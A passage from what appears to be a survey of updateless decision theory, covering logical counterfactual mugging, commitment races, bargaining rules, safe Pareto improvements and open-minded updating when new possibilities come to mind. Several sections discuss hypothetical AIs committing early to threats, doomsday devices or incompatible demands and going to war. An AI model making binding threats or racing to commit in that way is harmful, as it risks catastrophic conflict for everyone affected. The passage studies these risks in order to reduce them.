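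Omega's editing can also lead it to reward agents differently even though they behave alike. Suppose the real digit has the winning value, and two inductors, A and B, would do the same thing in every real situation. Most of A's wealth belongs to traders whose calculations Omega doesn't recognise, while most of B's belongs to traders whose calculations it does. Omega edits the calculations it recognises to see what each inductor would do if the digit had the losing value. The edited A still believes in the real digit, so it pays, and Omega rewards A. The edited B believes in the false digit and refuses to pay, so B gets nothing.

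One can conclude that the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards a way of calculating and does so by tampering with the agent's prior. If someone simulated a version of you that believed the moon was about to hit the Earth, and then rewarded or punished you for what that version did, you probably couldn't do much about it. On this view, such problems are about controlling the computation that the predictor runs, and the agent doesn't have to care about impossible worlds.

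A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes the false world differently. The commenter expects that anyone who calculates the digit in the world where it is even will eventually find it to be even, and likewise if it is odd. A simulated agent would then see no signs of tampering, and calculating first would earn it nothing. Mathematics doesn't settle which description is right, because both describe an inconsistent world.

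### How far the charge of unfairness goes

A commenter pointed out in reply that the charge doesn't apply to the version of the problem in which Omega forecasts your payment before anyone can calculate the digit, because Omega never has to edit a trader. Inductors A and B begin equally ignorant, and if both will pay when asked, a good forecaster will expect both to pay.

Omega might still find A's obscure workings harder to predict. In that version, an agent that always pays can expect $4.25 if Omega gives it a 95% chance of paying, but only $2.50 if Omega gives it 60%. But an imperfect predictor would favour predictable payers even if it tossed an ordinary coin. The example of the two inductors therefore shows a fault in one way of setting up logical counterfactual mugging, but doesn't support the argument's broader conclusion.

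The argument also relies on an inductor at its limit, which no machine reaches. Another commenter objected that the problem was always meant for digits the agent can't work out in advance, and that an inductor won't predict a digit far enough away.

Demski suggested a test of fairness in the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). A problem is fair if Omega copies you and shows the copy evidence that you now think you might see, but unfair if Omega gives the copy a completely different prior. An agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit thinks it might be odd, so a problem in which its copy finds an odd digit is fair. An agent whose maker stored the digits of pi in its memory never expected to find anything else, so a problem in which its copy believes in a false digit is unfair. The charge of unfairness is therefore strongest when the reconstruction route requires ignorance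 that the agent never had.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024), part of Diffractor's series, therefore relies on real past selves. It denies that there is an objective fact about what you would believe if the digits of pi were different. Even if there were, a self in that situation isn't in your past and could never have bound you. The post recommends judging effects on branches that didn't happen by the beliefs of your latest past self that could have made the commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. A more recent self would already know the outcome, while a much earlier one would have preferred to learn more before committing.

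This is the fixed-prior route with a separate date for each fact. The past self's wishes can also be outweighed. A promise worth keeping when one life is at stake might not be worth keeping when the whole world is at stake.

### Gains for everyone, and gambles

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two classes of problem. In an *all-upside* case, being updateless makes no branch worse off. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, an agent that sticks to taking one box gets $1 million in its actual situation, instead of $1,000. In a *mixed-upside* case, one branch loses so that another can gain. The agent that hands Omega $100 gets nothing for it, and the benefit goes to a possible self it no longer believes in. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

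A commenter replied that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. Taking one box ensures that the situation with the empty box never arises, whereas the self asked to pay Omega exists whether or not it pays. Demski agreed and expressed the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment replaces some possible worlds with definitely better ones, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

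Artificial ignorance matters mainly for the gambles. In an all-upside case, the agent only has to recognise the better policy and doesn't need to know exactly how likely anything was. Demski therefore thought the two classes might need different mechanisms, with a strong guarantee for all-upside cases and something weaker and messier for gambles.

Demski's example of the mess is a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. The agent should ignore enough to be willing to pay, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem. How many of its methods for recognising primes may it use? Suppose Omega picks a hundred-digit number. If the number is prime, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid $100 had it not been prime. The number is in fact composite, though it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, and each further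 fact raises the odds:

| What the less informed self knows | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes, so it says one half | 50% | $4,950 |
| How common primes of this size are | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Also that the number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1.30% | $32 |
| Also that 5 does not divide it | 1.63% | $65 |
| The result of a full test | 0% | −$100 |

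As the self learns more, the recommendation changes from paying to refusing, back to paying, and then to refusing again. Even if we exclude the self in the first row as too ignorant and the one in the last row as too well informed, the rows between them still disagree, and nothing about primes makes any one of them the right place to stop.

A commenter argued that an agent can't simply give up on mixed-upside cases, because an agent that would refuse to pay tomorrow has reason to turn itself today into one that will. Demski answered that dynamic consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case we might have to give it up and find another way to get whatever we wanted it for.

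The commenter then built an agent that looks for short proofs. Its predictor can use medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, but settling the digit takes a long proof. The agent pays, because it can prove that paying leads to −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other. But it can't prove what refusing would lead to. An agent too weak to find the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find, so it can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit has the winning value. If there were such a proof, the predictor could prove "if the digit had the losing value, the agent would pay" for every agent, because the "if" part is false, and would reward them all.

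Demski thought a logical inductor could do better by guessing from experience that a digit is hard to work out, and the commenter conceded that this might work. The agent could then choose a successor program early and let it run, but this is policy selection again, and it is still unclear how long the agent should think before choosing.

### Deciding how much to forget

Another participant in that discussion wanted to avoid artificial ignorance of mathematics. Suppose Omega would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would give it $1 otherwise. You can hardly doubt that the second prime is 3, but you can be unsure how Omega chose the statement that it is 4. If Omega picks true and false statements with equal chance, paying may be a good policy. If it searches for complicated falsehoods, you should refuse, even when you can't tell that the statement is false.

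This replaces a strange kind of ignorance with a familiar one, but you still have to set aside the fact that Omega asked you about this statement. The participant didn't know how far back to rewind. If you keep going, you end up reasoning from the initial conditions of the universe. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), written after a week of conversations with people who work on the theory, found no agreement about how far back an agent should go.

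An ideal updateless agent chooses its policy from a position of maximal ignorance. A bounded agent that forgets that much can't work out a policy, and it may not even be able to express what it wants if its goals refer to things it has forgotten. So it has to decide how much to forget, and that choice determines which more ignorant agent it obeys.

It should make this choice by considering what the other agent is like, without looking at what that agent would recommend. Otherwise, someone who knew that Omega's number was composite could look through the table and pick a row where the recommendation is to refuse. But the choosing agent has already done the arithmetic, and comparing candidates may well reveal their recommendations.

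An agent also can't forget mathematical facts in any combination. Suppose it knows the parity of one digit, the parity of the next, and whether the two parities match. Any two of these facts imply the third, so an agent that keeps two has kept all three. This leaves five possible states of knowledge, instead of the eight there would be if the facts were independent.

Perhaps an agent should follow the policy that it would choose if it knew only what all its possible selves know, since all of them could accept that policy. If the unknown fact is the result of a coin flip, this less informed agent knows everything except how the coin landed. If the unknown fact is a digit of pi, the agent must first decide whether a self that finds a different digit is one of its possible selves, and by then it knows that no such self could exist.

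## From 2019: races to commit first

Omega follows fixed rules and gains nothing by hurrying, so an agent that deals only with Omega can take its prior from any date it likes. That changes when the other party is also choosing a policy. In June 2019, Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT gives little guidance when two updateless agents meet. Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo described a wider problem, in which agents commit before they have thought enough to do it well.

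### Two agents that both want to move first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose you gain 10 if you keep going and the other driver swerves. If you swerve, you hit a bush and lose 20, and if neither of you swerves, you each lose 100. An updateless driver does well against one who updates. It adopts a policy of never swerving, and once the other driver finds this out, they swerve, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. The updateless driver can also adopt a policy of ignoring threats, which makes threatening it pointless.

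Two updateless drivers can't both have this advantage, because each has to settle its policy before looking at the other's. Demski compares this to having everyone write down a decision at the same moment without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate. Let *s* be the probability your prior gives to the other driver's swerving. Never swerving is then worth

10*s* − 100(1 − *s*) = 110*s* − 100,

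which is better than −20 if *s* is above 8/11, or about 73%. If both drivers start out 80% sure that the other will swerve, they crash.

Drivers who update can avoid this by learning. If they have seen that cars from the north usually swerve, each knows what to do. Demski suspects that agents need experience of this kind, real or imagined, to settle on one of several stable outcomes, and an updateless agent chooses its policy without that experience. Even experience doesn't guarantee a good result, because agents that rehearse a game in their heads have in effect turned it into a repeated game, and repeated games have many stable outcomes, some of them very bad.

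A single agent can coordinate with its other possible selves from behind a veil of ignorance because they all start from the same prior, but two different agents may start from different priors. Economists often assume a *common prior*, meaning that people's beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. Demski thinks this assumption works tolerably well in practice because everyone has learned a great deal from the same world. But if two agents set aside what they have learned, they also set aside what made their beliefs similar, and neither can then tell what information the other is ignoring.

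An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, since it can decide early to wait. It also wants to know how everyone else will react to its policy. When two such agents meet, each tries to work out how the other would respond to it, without letting the other's actual choice influence its own. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The race also makes the decision harder. Choosing a whole policy takes more work than choosing an action, but an agent that wants others to take its policy into account has to choose quickly, and in a way simple enough for them to predict the result.

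One commenter doubted that thinking for longer could hurt. They argued that if a clever opponent makes himself reckless because he expects you to swerve, your way of deciding has influenced him, so you could discourage him by being willing to crash. Another commenter offered a counterexample in which you play Chicken against a version of UDT that searches for proofs and has enough computing power to simulate you. You can reason that if you keep going, it will prove that you do, and swerve, so you keep going and win. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the extra computing power puts the UDT agent at a disadvantage.

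### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses only by the expected consequences of its actions and doesn't care how its present options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats itself unless it is worried enough about its reputation. So when two consequentialists divide something, the one that commits first can get most of it. A *commitment race* is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done.

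"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things. Suppose Alice commits on Monday and Bob, who has heard nothing, commits on Tuesday. Neither is first in this sense, because neither could respond to the other. If Alice foresees on Monday what Bob will do on Tuesday, Bob is first, even though he commits a day later.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so a consequentialist has a strong reason to do it early. A bounded agent then has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs before committing. Agents as a group would do better if they all learned more first, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that a capable agent would never make a foolish commitment, since the agent may make it while it is less capable than it will later become.

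Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code, and might find it easier to convince others that it had. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was fortunate that she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding either. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be certain that commitment races are a big problem, but argues that the stakes justify more thought.

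Derek Parfit had described a similar situation in 1984. You share an island with a man who always carries out his threats, and he makes you work for him by threatening to blow up the island. You would benefit from becoming someone who always ignores threats, as long as he can tell, because he would then have no reason to make any. But suppose he forgets that you have changed and threatens you again to get a coconut. You refuse, and he blows you both up. Parfit held that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. The disagreement over this case is much like the one about resolute choice, except that keeping to the plan here kills you both.

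### Two fair demands that clash

Agents can also make incompatible commitments without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

Suppose two players can agree on any pair of payoffs on or below the lines joining (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0), and each gets 0 if they don't agree. Along the sloping line, if the first player gets *x*, the second gets 20 − 2*x*. Two well-known rules for a fair bargain give different answers:

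- The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the players' gains. Along the flat top the product is 10*x*, which rises to 50 at *x* = 5. Along the slope it is *x*(20 − 2*x*), which falls from 50 as *x* increases. The solution is therefore (5, 10).
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both players the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Each could hope for 10, so their payoffs must be equal. Setting *x* = 20 − 2*x* gives about 6.7 each.

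If the first player insists on 6.7, the second can get at most 6.7, and if the second insists on 10, the first can get at most 5. So no agreement can satisfy both when each player adopts the rule that favours it. Had each adopted the other's rule, the first would have asked for 5 and the second for 6.7, and they could have met both demands with some left over.

An agent on the fixed-prior route that adopts its rule early will keep to it even after learning that the other player chose differently, unless its policy allows for this. The agent could make its commitment conditional, for example by insisting on 6.7 unless the other player has already committed to something incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) explains why this may fail. Two AIs might each be able to bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, with a delay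 before either can check what the other has done. Each may reason that the other will demand more from an AI known to back down when demands conflict, and so commit unconditionally.

Kokotajlo adds that an agent has to think hard about which exceptions to allow. While doing so, it may discover that another agent will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If it makes an exception for that agent, it has already given in to the threat.

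### Committing late as if it had been early

The reconstruction route seems to remove the need to commit quickly. An agent can take its time thinking about fairness and still act as if it had committed first. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested this, describing UDT as a power to travel back in logical time.

Reconstructing an earlier commitment works only if other agents can predict the later reasoning and respond to it. Suppose you and another agent have $10 to divide. The other agent commits early to demanding $9, and neither of you gets anything if you refuse. Later, you consider whether you should have committed to refusing anything less than $5. When the other agent commits, it assigns probability *r* to your refusing the $9 demand. Demanding $9 is then worth 9(1 − *r*) dollars to it, and demanding $5 is worth $5, so it demands $9 if *r* is below 4/9.

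If the other agent can follow your reasoning, being someone who would refuse makes *r* close to 1. The agent then asks for $5, and you get the benefit of a commitment without having made it early. But suppose the agent can't follow your reasoning and sets *r* at 20% based on its beliefs about agents in general. It will demand $9 whatever your policy is, so you get $1 if you accept and nothing if you refuse. If you choose using a reconstructed prior that describes this situation correctly, you will therefore accept. An early, simple commitment still has an advantage here, because an agent that can simulate only a hundred steps of your reasoning won't learn what you decide after that.

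Other agents may not need to follow every step of the reasoning, since they might know that agents who reconstruct usually refuse unfair demands. Reconstruction is therefore most useful when the reasoning is long but others can easily guess its conclusion, though in those cases there is often less to gain from reasoning at length.

Deciding what the less informed self knows is still a problem. Kokotajlo replied to the commenter that every method he knew of failed in some way. An imagined self that knows others are likely to threaten you may commit to giving in, while one that knows too little will make commitments that you can now see are stupid.

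Two agents that both reconstruct may also imagine different less informed selves. Demski was somewhat hopeful about this, because veils built carefully from what agents have learned about the possibilities seem more likely to match than crude early priors. But agents who share a veil may still favour threats. Suppose that from behind it you are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that threats gain the strong 30 and lose the weak 10. A policy of making threats when strong is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 on average, so everyone behind the veil would favour it.

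Kokotajlo has also suggested that an agent remain actually ignorant of some things. At first, it could commit only to keep thinking and to avoid considering in detail what threatening agents might do until it understands bargaining better. Its reasoning would improve, and it wouldn't have to forget other agents' commitments because it wouldn't yet know them. However, it would be hard for the agent to think about bargaining without imagining other agents to bargain with.

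### Making bullying unprofitable

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose someone demands $6 of the $10, and you think $5 is fair. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less than

(5/6) × $6 = $5.

You get about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 you would get by always accepting, but nobody profits by asking you for more than $5. You also avoid outright conflict with someone who honestly believes that $6 is fair.

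Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a more general principle that a player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than in the bargain the player considers fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. In one simple version, each player gets what the *other* player thinks it deserves. In the clash between the two bargaining rules, the first player gets 5 and the second 6.7. Each gets less than it wanted, but they avoid a fight. A player's own view of fairness affects only what the other player receives, so neither can gain by exaggerating what it deserves.

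This is a good answer for agents that know how each other will respond. The trouble is that the other agent may have committed itself before it knew. Suppose 3% of agents will simply hand over $9 when asked, and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule, so that a demand for $9 earns an average of $4.90 from them. The demand is then worth

0.03 × $9 + 0.97 × $4.90 ≈ $5.02,

which is slightly more than the $5 from a fair demand. If the rest always refused, demanding $9 would pay only if more than five-ninths of agents gave in. Harsher responses therefore deter more bullies, but they also waste more when the other side has made an honest mistake about fairness.

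Martín Soto objected that the other player can use the same trick on you, by penalising you more the further your idea of fairness is from theirs. You might then do better by adopting their idea. Yudkowsky answered that you should refuse unfair offers from anyone who tries this, and that he expected sufficiently capable agents to see that they shouldn't try. Soto asked why most capable agents would agree about this when their views depend on what they believed early on. He later extended this argument to learning in general.

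Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that a structural problem had no known solution, and said that the aim had been to describe what a solution should look like. Kokotajlo agreed that properly rational agents would probably manage, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be properly rational. DiGiovanni takes a similar position in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expecting smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finding the usual arguments for this overconfident.

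### Time to withdraw

Another approach gives agents time to withdraw their commitments. Under the *boomerang protocol*, agents register commitments with a shared authority, such as an international body or a computer network. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, then opens the decision once the delay is over. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from announcing that they won't back down. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other's.

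Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken, with a delay of one minute. After one second Alice commits to keep going, and after two seconds Bob does the same. Because Bob is second, he can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, so she gains 10 and Bob loses 20. Without the protocol, each would have lost 100. A further rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on a later offer. Bob can then propose that they both stop, and that he pay Alice 1 and publicly admit she is braver. This leaves Alice with 11 and Bob with −1.

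The protocol needs everyone to commit through the same authority, but a bully would rather commit elsewhere. Someone could also announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to seal it, which would make an early commitment credible again. And Bob may still refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten Alice. More fundamentally, the protocol depends on clock time, so it doesn't help agents that respond to predictions of each other's choices without registering anything, which is where being updateless matters most.

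### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that agents never had much reason to hurry. On this view, an agent only has to commit before it simulates others closely enough to read their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. It can therefore deliberately avoid looking at the others and take its time choosing a moderate demand, with a built-in penalty in case the demands overlap.

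In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each will destroy anything above 49% that the other takes, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x*%, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so *x* = 47. If both demand *d*% and allow the other only the remaining 100 − *d*, the same calculation gives each of them 200 − 3*d*. Demands of 55% leave 35% each, and demands of 60% leave only 20% each. The penalty keeps small disagreements fairly cheap, but doesn't do much for the two AIs in DiGiovanni's example.

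The second part of the penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if it was wrong.

Within four days of publishing the post, its author had largely withdrawn the argument. The first worry was that agents might imagine each other accurately by accident, and so learn too much before committing. The second, more serious worry was about adding an exception to your commitment, so that you give in to any agent that made itself immovable *before* it could foresee the exception. This seems to have no downside, because by definition the exception can't have encouraged those agents. But if everyone adds it, an agent wins by making itself immovable without thinking. The agent that demands $9 because it can't follow your reasoning poses the same difficulty.

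A commenter replied that refusing an immovable agent punishes the earlier decision to become one. If exploiters often hide behind immovable successors, everyone will come to suspect and refuse such agents. The author thought this might be right, but it works only if your refusal influences minds that may be too simple to simulate you. The graded penalty remains from the original proposal, and it can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

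### Making a clash less costly

DiGiovanni's agenda is mainly about making conflict less harmful when agents can't agree on what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni counts a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment, so the proposal also applies to updateless agents.

For example, suppose two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values, and B demands 80% for its own and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can keep its demand but add a commitment to try to take over without a doomsday device if their demands clash, provided the other has added such a commitment too. This makes a clash less destructive without weakening either agent's bargaining position.

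A related idea is the *surrogate goal*, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent designs its successor to care about a new goal slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has reason to threaten the new goal, and carrying out that threat doesn't harm the agent's original goal.

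Even if such a change would make everyone better off, each agent still needs a reason to accept it. If conflict becomes less harmful, the other side might demand more. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

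DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, identify conditions under which agents would choose the same improvement for themselves, one that leaves none of them worse off than if they had given in completely to the others' demands. In the clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the first player would get at least 5 and the second at least 6.7. The simple version of Yudkowsky's principle gives these same payoffs, but here the players don't have to change their demands.

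The result depends on three demanding assumptions. The first is that agents choose their commitments independently, so none announces a commitment to influence another. The second is that they don't expect agents who reject the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. The third is that they can check what another agent's program would have done in response to different commitments. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the first assumption may not be essential, but thinks all three need more study.

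Safe Pareto improvements don't remove the incentive to commit early to a large demand. They may also need to be adopted early, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers might first make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. An agent on the fixed-prior route is especially exposed to this risk because it can't allow for an arrangement its early self never thought of.

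## 2023: revising the original prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility its early self never considered. In July 2023, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk asked what an updateless agent should do in that case. Their post, *Open-minded updatelessness*, is the fullest statement of the reconstruction route.

### Possibilities that the prior leaves out

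You are uncertain about a possibility if you have considered it and given it some probability, and unaware of it if you have never considered it. In a board game, you might be uncertain what your opponent will do next and also unaware of a crucial rule. *Awareness growth* means coming to conceive of a possibility you were unaware of, for example by discovering the rule halfway through the game.

Ordinary updating can't handle a possibility you hadn't thought of. If you think X and Y are the only possibilities, you give "X or Y" a probability of 1. Conditioning on evidence never lowers a probability of 1, so when you later think of a third possibility, Z, you have to give it a probability of 0. To give Z a higher probability, you need a new prior that covers all three.

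A *closed-minded* agent, which keeps its plan whatever it discovers, may do very badly if its prior left out something important. Its plan may also become impossible to follow, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the planned move and the plan includes no alternative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers don't think this second problem matters much, because the agent could follow the nearest plan that the rule allows, or be open-minded only in such cases.

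When an *open-minded* agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at time 0, when it became updateless. This prior covers all the possibilities it is now aware of. The agent then switches to the best policy under that prior, choosing among policies that fit what it has already done. It still doesn't condition on its observations, so it isn't supposed to give a new possibility extra weight because of what it has seen.

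### A driver who always dares

The post's main example is a version of Chicken with smaller stakes than before. Alice plays against a predictor that knows her policy and moves first. The predictor either swerves or dares, which means driving straight on, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they both dare and crash.

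A *normal* predictor makes the best response to Alice's policy, so it swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. A *crazy* predictor dares whatever her policy is. It need not be irrational, since it may have unusual preferences or have predicted Alice wrongly. In a more realistic negotiation, it might have committed itself to an idea of fairness that Alice had never come across.

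Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Alice's two serious options are then worth:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Being willing to swerve leaves Alice 1 worse off against a normal predictor and 9 better off against a crazy one, so it is worthwhile if 9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/10.

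Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring, certain that the predictor will swerve. The predictor dares, which makes her think of the crazy type. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what value of *p* she should have started with. Suppose she decides on one half, because she sees no reason to favour either type. Always daring would then have been worth −5, so she swerves.

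But if she decides that *p* should have been 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she still dares. Only a crazy predictor would dare against that policy, so she knows she will crash. She accepts a sure loss because of what her policy gains in other cases, as an agent does when it pays Omega. If Alice instead updated on the predictor's move, she would swerve whatever *p* was, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. Open-minded choice therefore differs both from updating and from keeping the old plan.

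### Daring in order to be thought crazy

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. Suppose it foresees that once she thinks of the crazy type, she will settle on a *p* above 1/10. It can then dare in order to make her think of that type. She revises her prior and swerves, losing 1. A closed-minded Alice would have dared anyway, so the predictor would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

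The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent *exploitable* through awareness growth if an adversary can gain by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's revised policy does worse against that adversary than its old one would have. The agent judges both policies by its new beliefs. In the example, Alice's new beliefs imply that swerving gets −1 against a normal predictor and that always daring would have got 0.

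The post defines two kinds of open-minded agent. An *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the best available policy under its revised prior. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

No agent can always have both properties. If Alice's revised *p* is one half, the best policy under her new prior is to swerve when the predictor dares, and a normal predictor can exploit that. The only unexploitable policy that fits her original plan is to always dare, which is worth −5 instead of −1. The same conflict arises when an adversary can raise a possibility that changes which policy looks best, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average over the cases it now considers possible.

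The researchers prefer the ex-ante optimal agent because they think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to one kind of loss. It would have Alice crash into every crazy predictor to deny a normal one this kind of gain. They also point out that if Alice had known about both types from the start, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too, so her late discovery leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

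That is a good reply to the charge that open-mindedness creates a new weakness, but it doesn't remove the old one. Kokotajlo objected in the Center on Long-Term Risk discussion that the commitment race starts again. If agents revise their priors when they meet strategies they hadn't imagined, each has a reason to commit to strange strategies so that the others will consider them and give way. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent with something new, confident that the agent would then decide it should have planned to give in. Kokotajlo asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation.

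The researchers responded by asking Kokotajlo whether Alice should never swerve, even if she considered crazy predictors overwhelmingly likely. The question is fair because an agent that never swerves will crash into every opponent that really won't swerve.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that it is probably harder to influence someone's reconstructed prior than their updated beliefs. Once Alice has thought of crazy predictors, seeing another one dare doesn't change her prior. If she has settled on 5%, seeing more of them dare won't make her swerve. An adversary therefore has to keep finding possibilities she hasn't thought of.

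The researchers' last defence seems too strong. They argued that open-mindedness gives other agents a reason to make you aware only of things you would have wanted to know about from the start. But an adversary can choose which possibilities to raise. Suppose that Alice, having thought of the crazy type, assigns it 12% and the normal type 88%. Always daring is worth −1.2, so she swerves. A third type, the bluffer, dares at first but swerves at the last moment if she doesn't. If she thought of bluffers too, she would give them 25% and reduce the others in proportion, to 9% and 66%. Always daring would then be worth −0.9, and she would dare. A normal predictor therefore wants her to think of the crazy type but not the bluffer. Judged by the probabilities she would assign if she knew about all three types, learning only about the crazy type has led her to a worse choice.

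### Making room for a new possibility

So far Alice has simply picked a value of *p*. The theory assumes a method of setting a prior over whatever the agent is aware of, and it works only as well as that method does.

Alice could have prepared by giving some probability to a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that every specific hypothesis she has thought of is wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) use a catch-all for scientific theories in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. When someone proposes a new theory, it gets its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the older theories' probabilities stay the same. The Center's researchers took the word "open-minded" from Wenmackers and Romeijn.

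A commenter on the 2023 post suggested that a catch-all would reduce the problem to ordinary uncertainty. The researchers agreed that Alice should have one and that it might stop her from making a rash commitment. But she must still decide what to do when a specific possibility occurs to her, and a catch-all doesn't determine how much of its probability she should move to that possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), doubt that a catch-all is even well defined for the person using it. To understand "none of the above", that person would seem to need some grasp of every possibility, including those they can't describe.

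*Reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, requires less. Write P for your probabilities before your awareness grows and P⁺ for those afterwards. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that you had already considered, and you gave each some probability, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a cinema is showing either a French or a German film, and you think German is twice as likely. You have considered only thrillers and comedies, but then realise it might be a drama. This is an *expansion*, because it adds a case you had left out. If you instead realise that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, that is a *refinement*, because it splits the cases you already had. Either way, the rule requires you to keep thinking German is twice as likely as French, which seems sensible.

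However, the rule doesn't determine Alice's decision. At first she is aware of only one type of predictor, so there is no ratio between types for her to preserve. She can give the crazy type a probability of 1% or 99% without breaking the rule, and her decision depends on whether that probability is above 10%.

### When the old ratios should change

Even where the rule applies, it can give the wrong result, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had never occurred to you. This new possibility rightly makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

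Refinements can have the same effect. When you realise that the film's dialogue may be easy or hard, you might remember that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy. If you associate easy dialogue with thrillers, a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. You already knew about the owner, but you couldn't make the connection until you thought of dialogue as varying in difficulty.

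Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives a pair of cases that are harder to repair. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think there is a 50% chance that it is Bob and a 50% chance that it is the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. A reasonable revision would be 40% for the landlord, 40% for Bob and 20% for the other tenant. The landlord and Bob remain equally likely, but the probability that the singer is *a tenant* rises from 50% to 60%.

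In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion 50% each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You might now give the lion 40% and Stonehenge 10%, but heads should stay at 50%. Heads is still as likely as tails, but it is now more likely than the lion.

The two cases have the same formal structure:

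| | Before | After, in the shower | After, with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, or heads | 50% | 40% | 50% |
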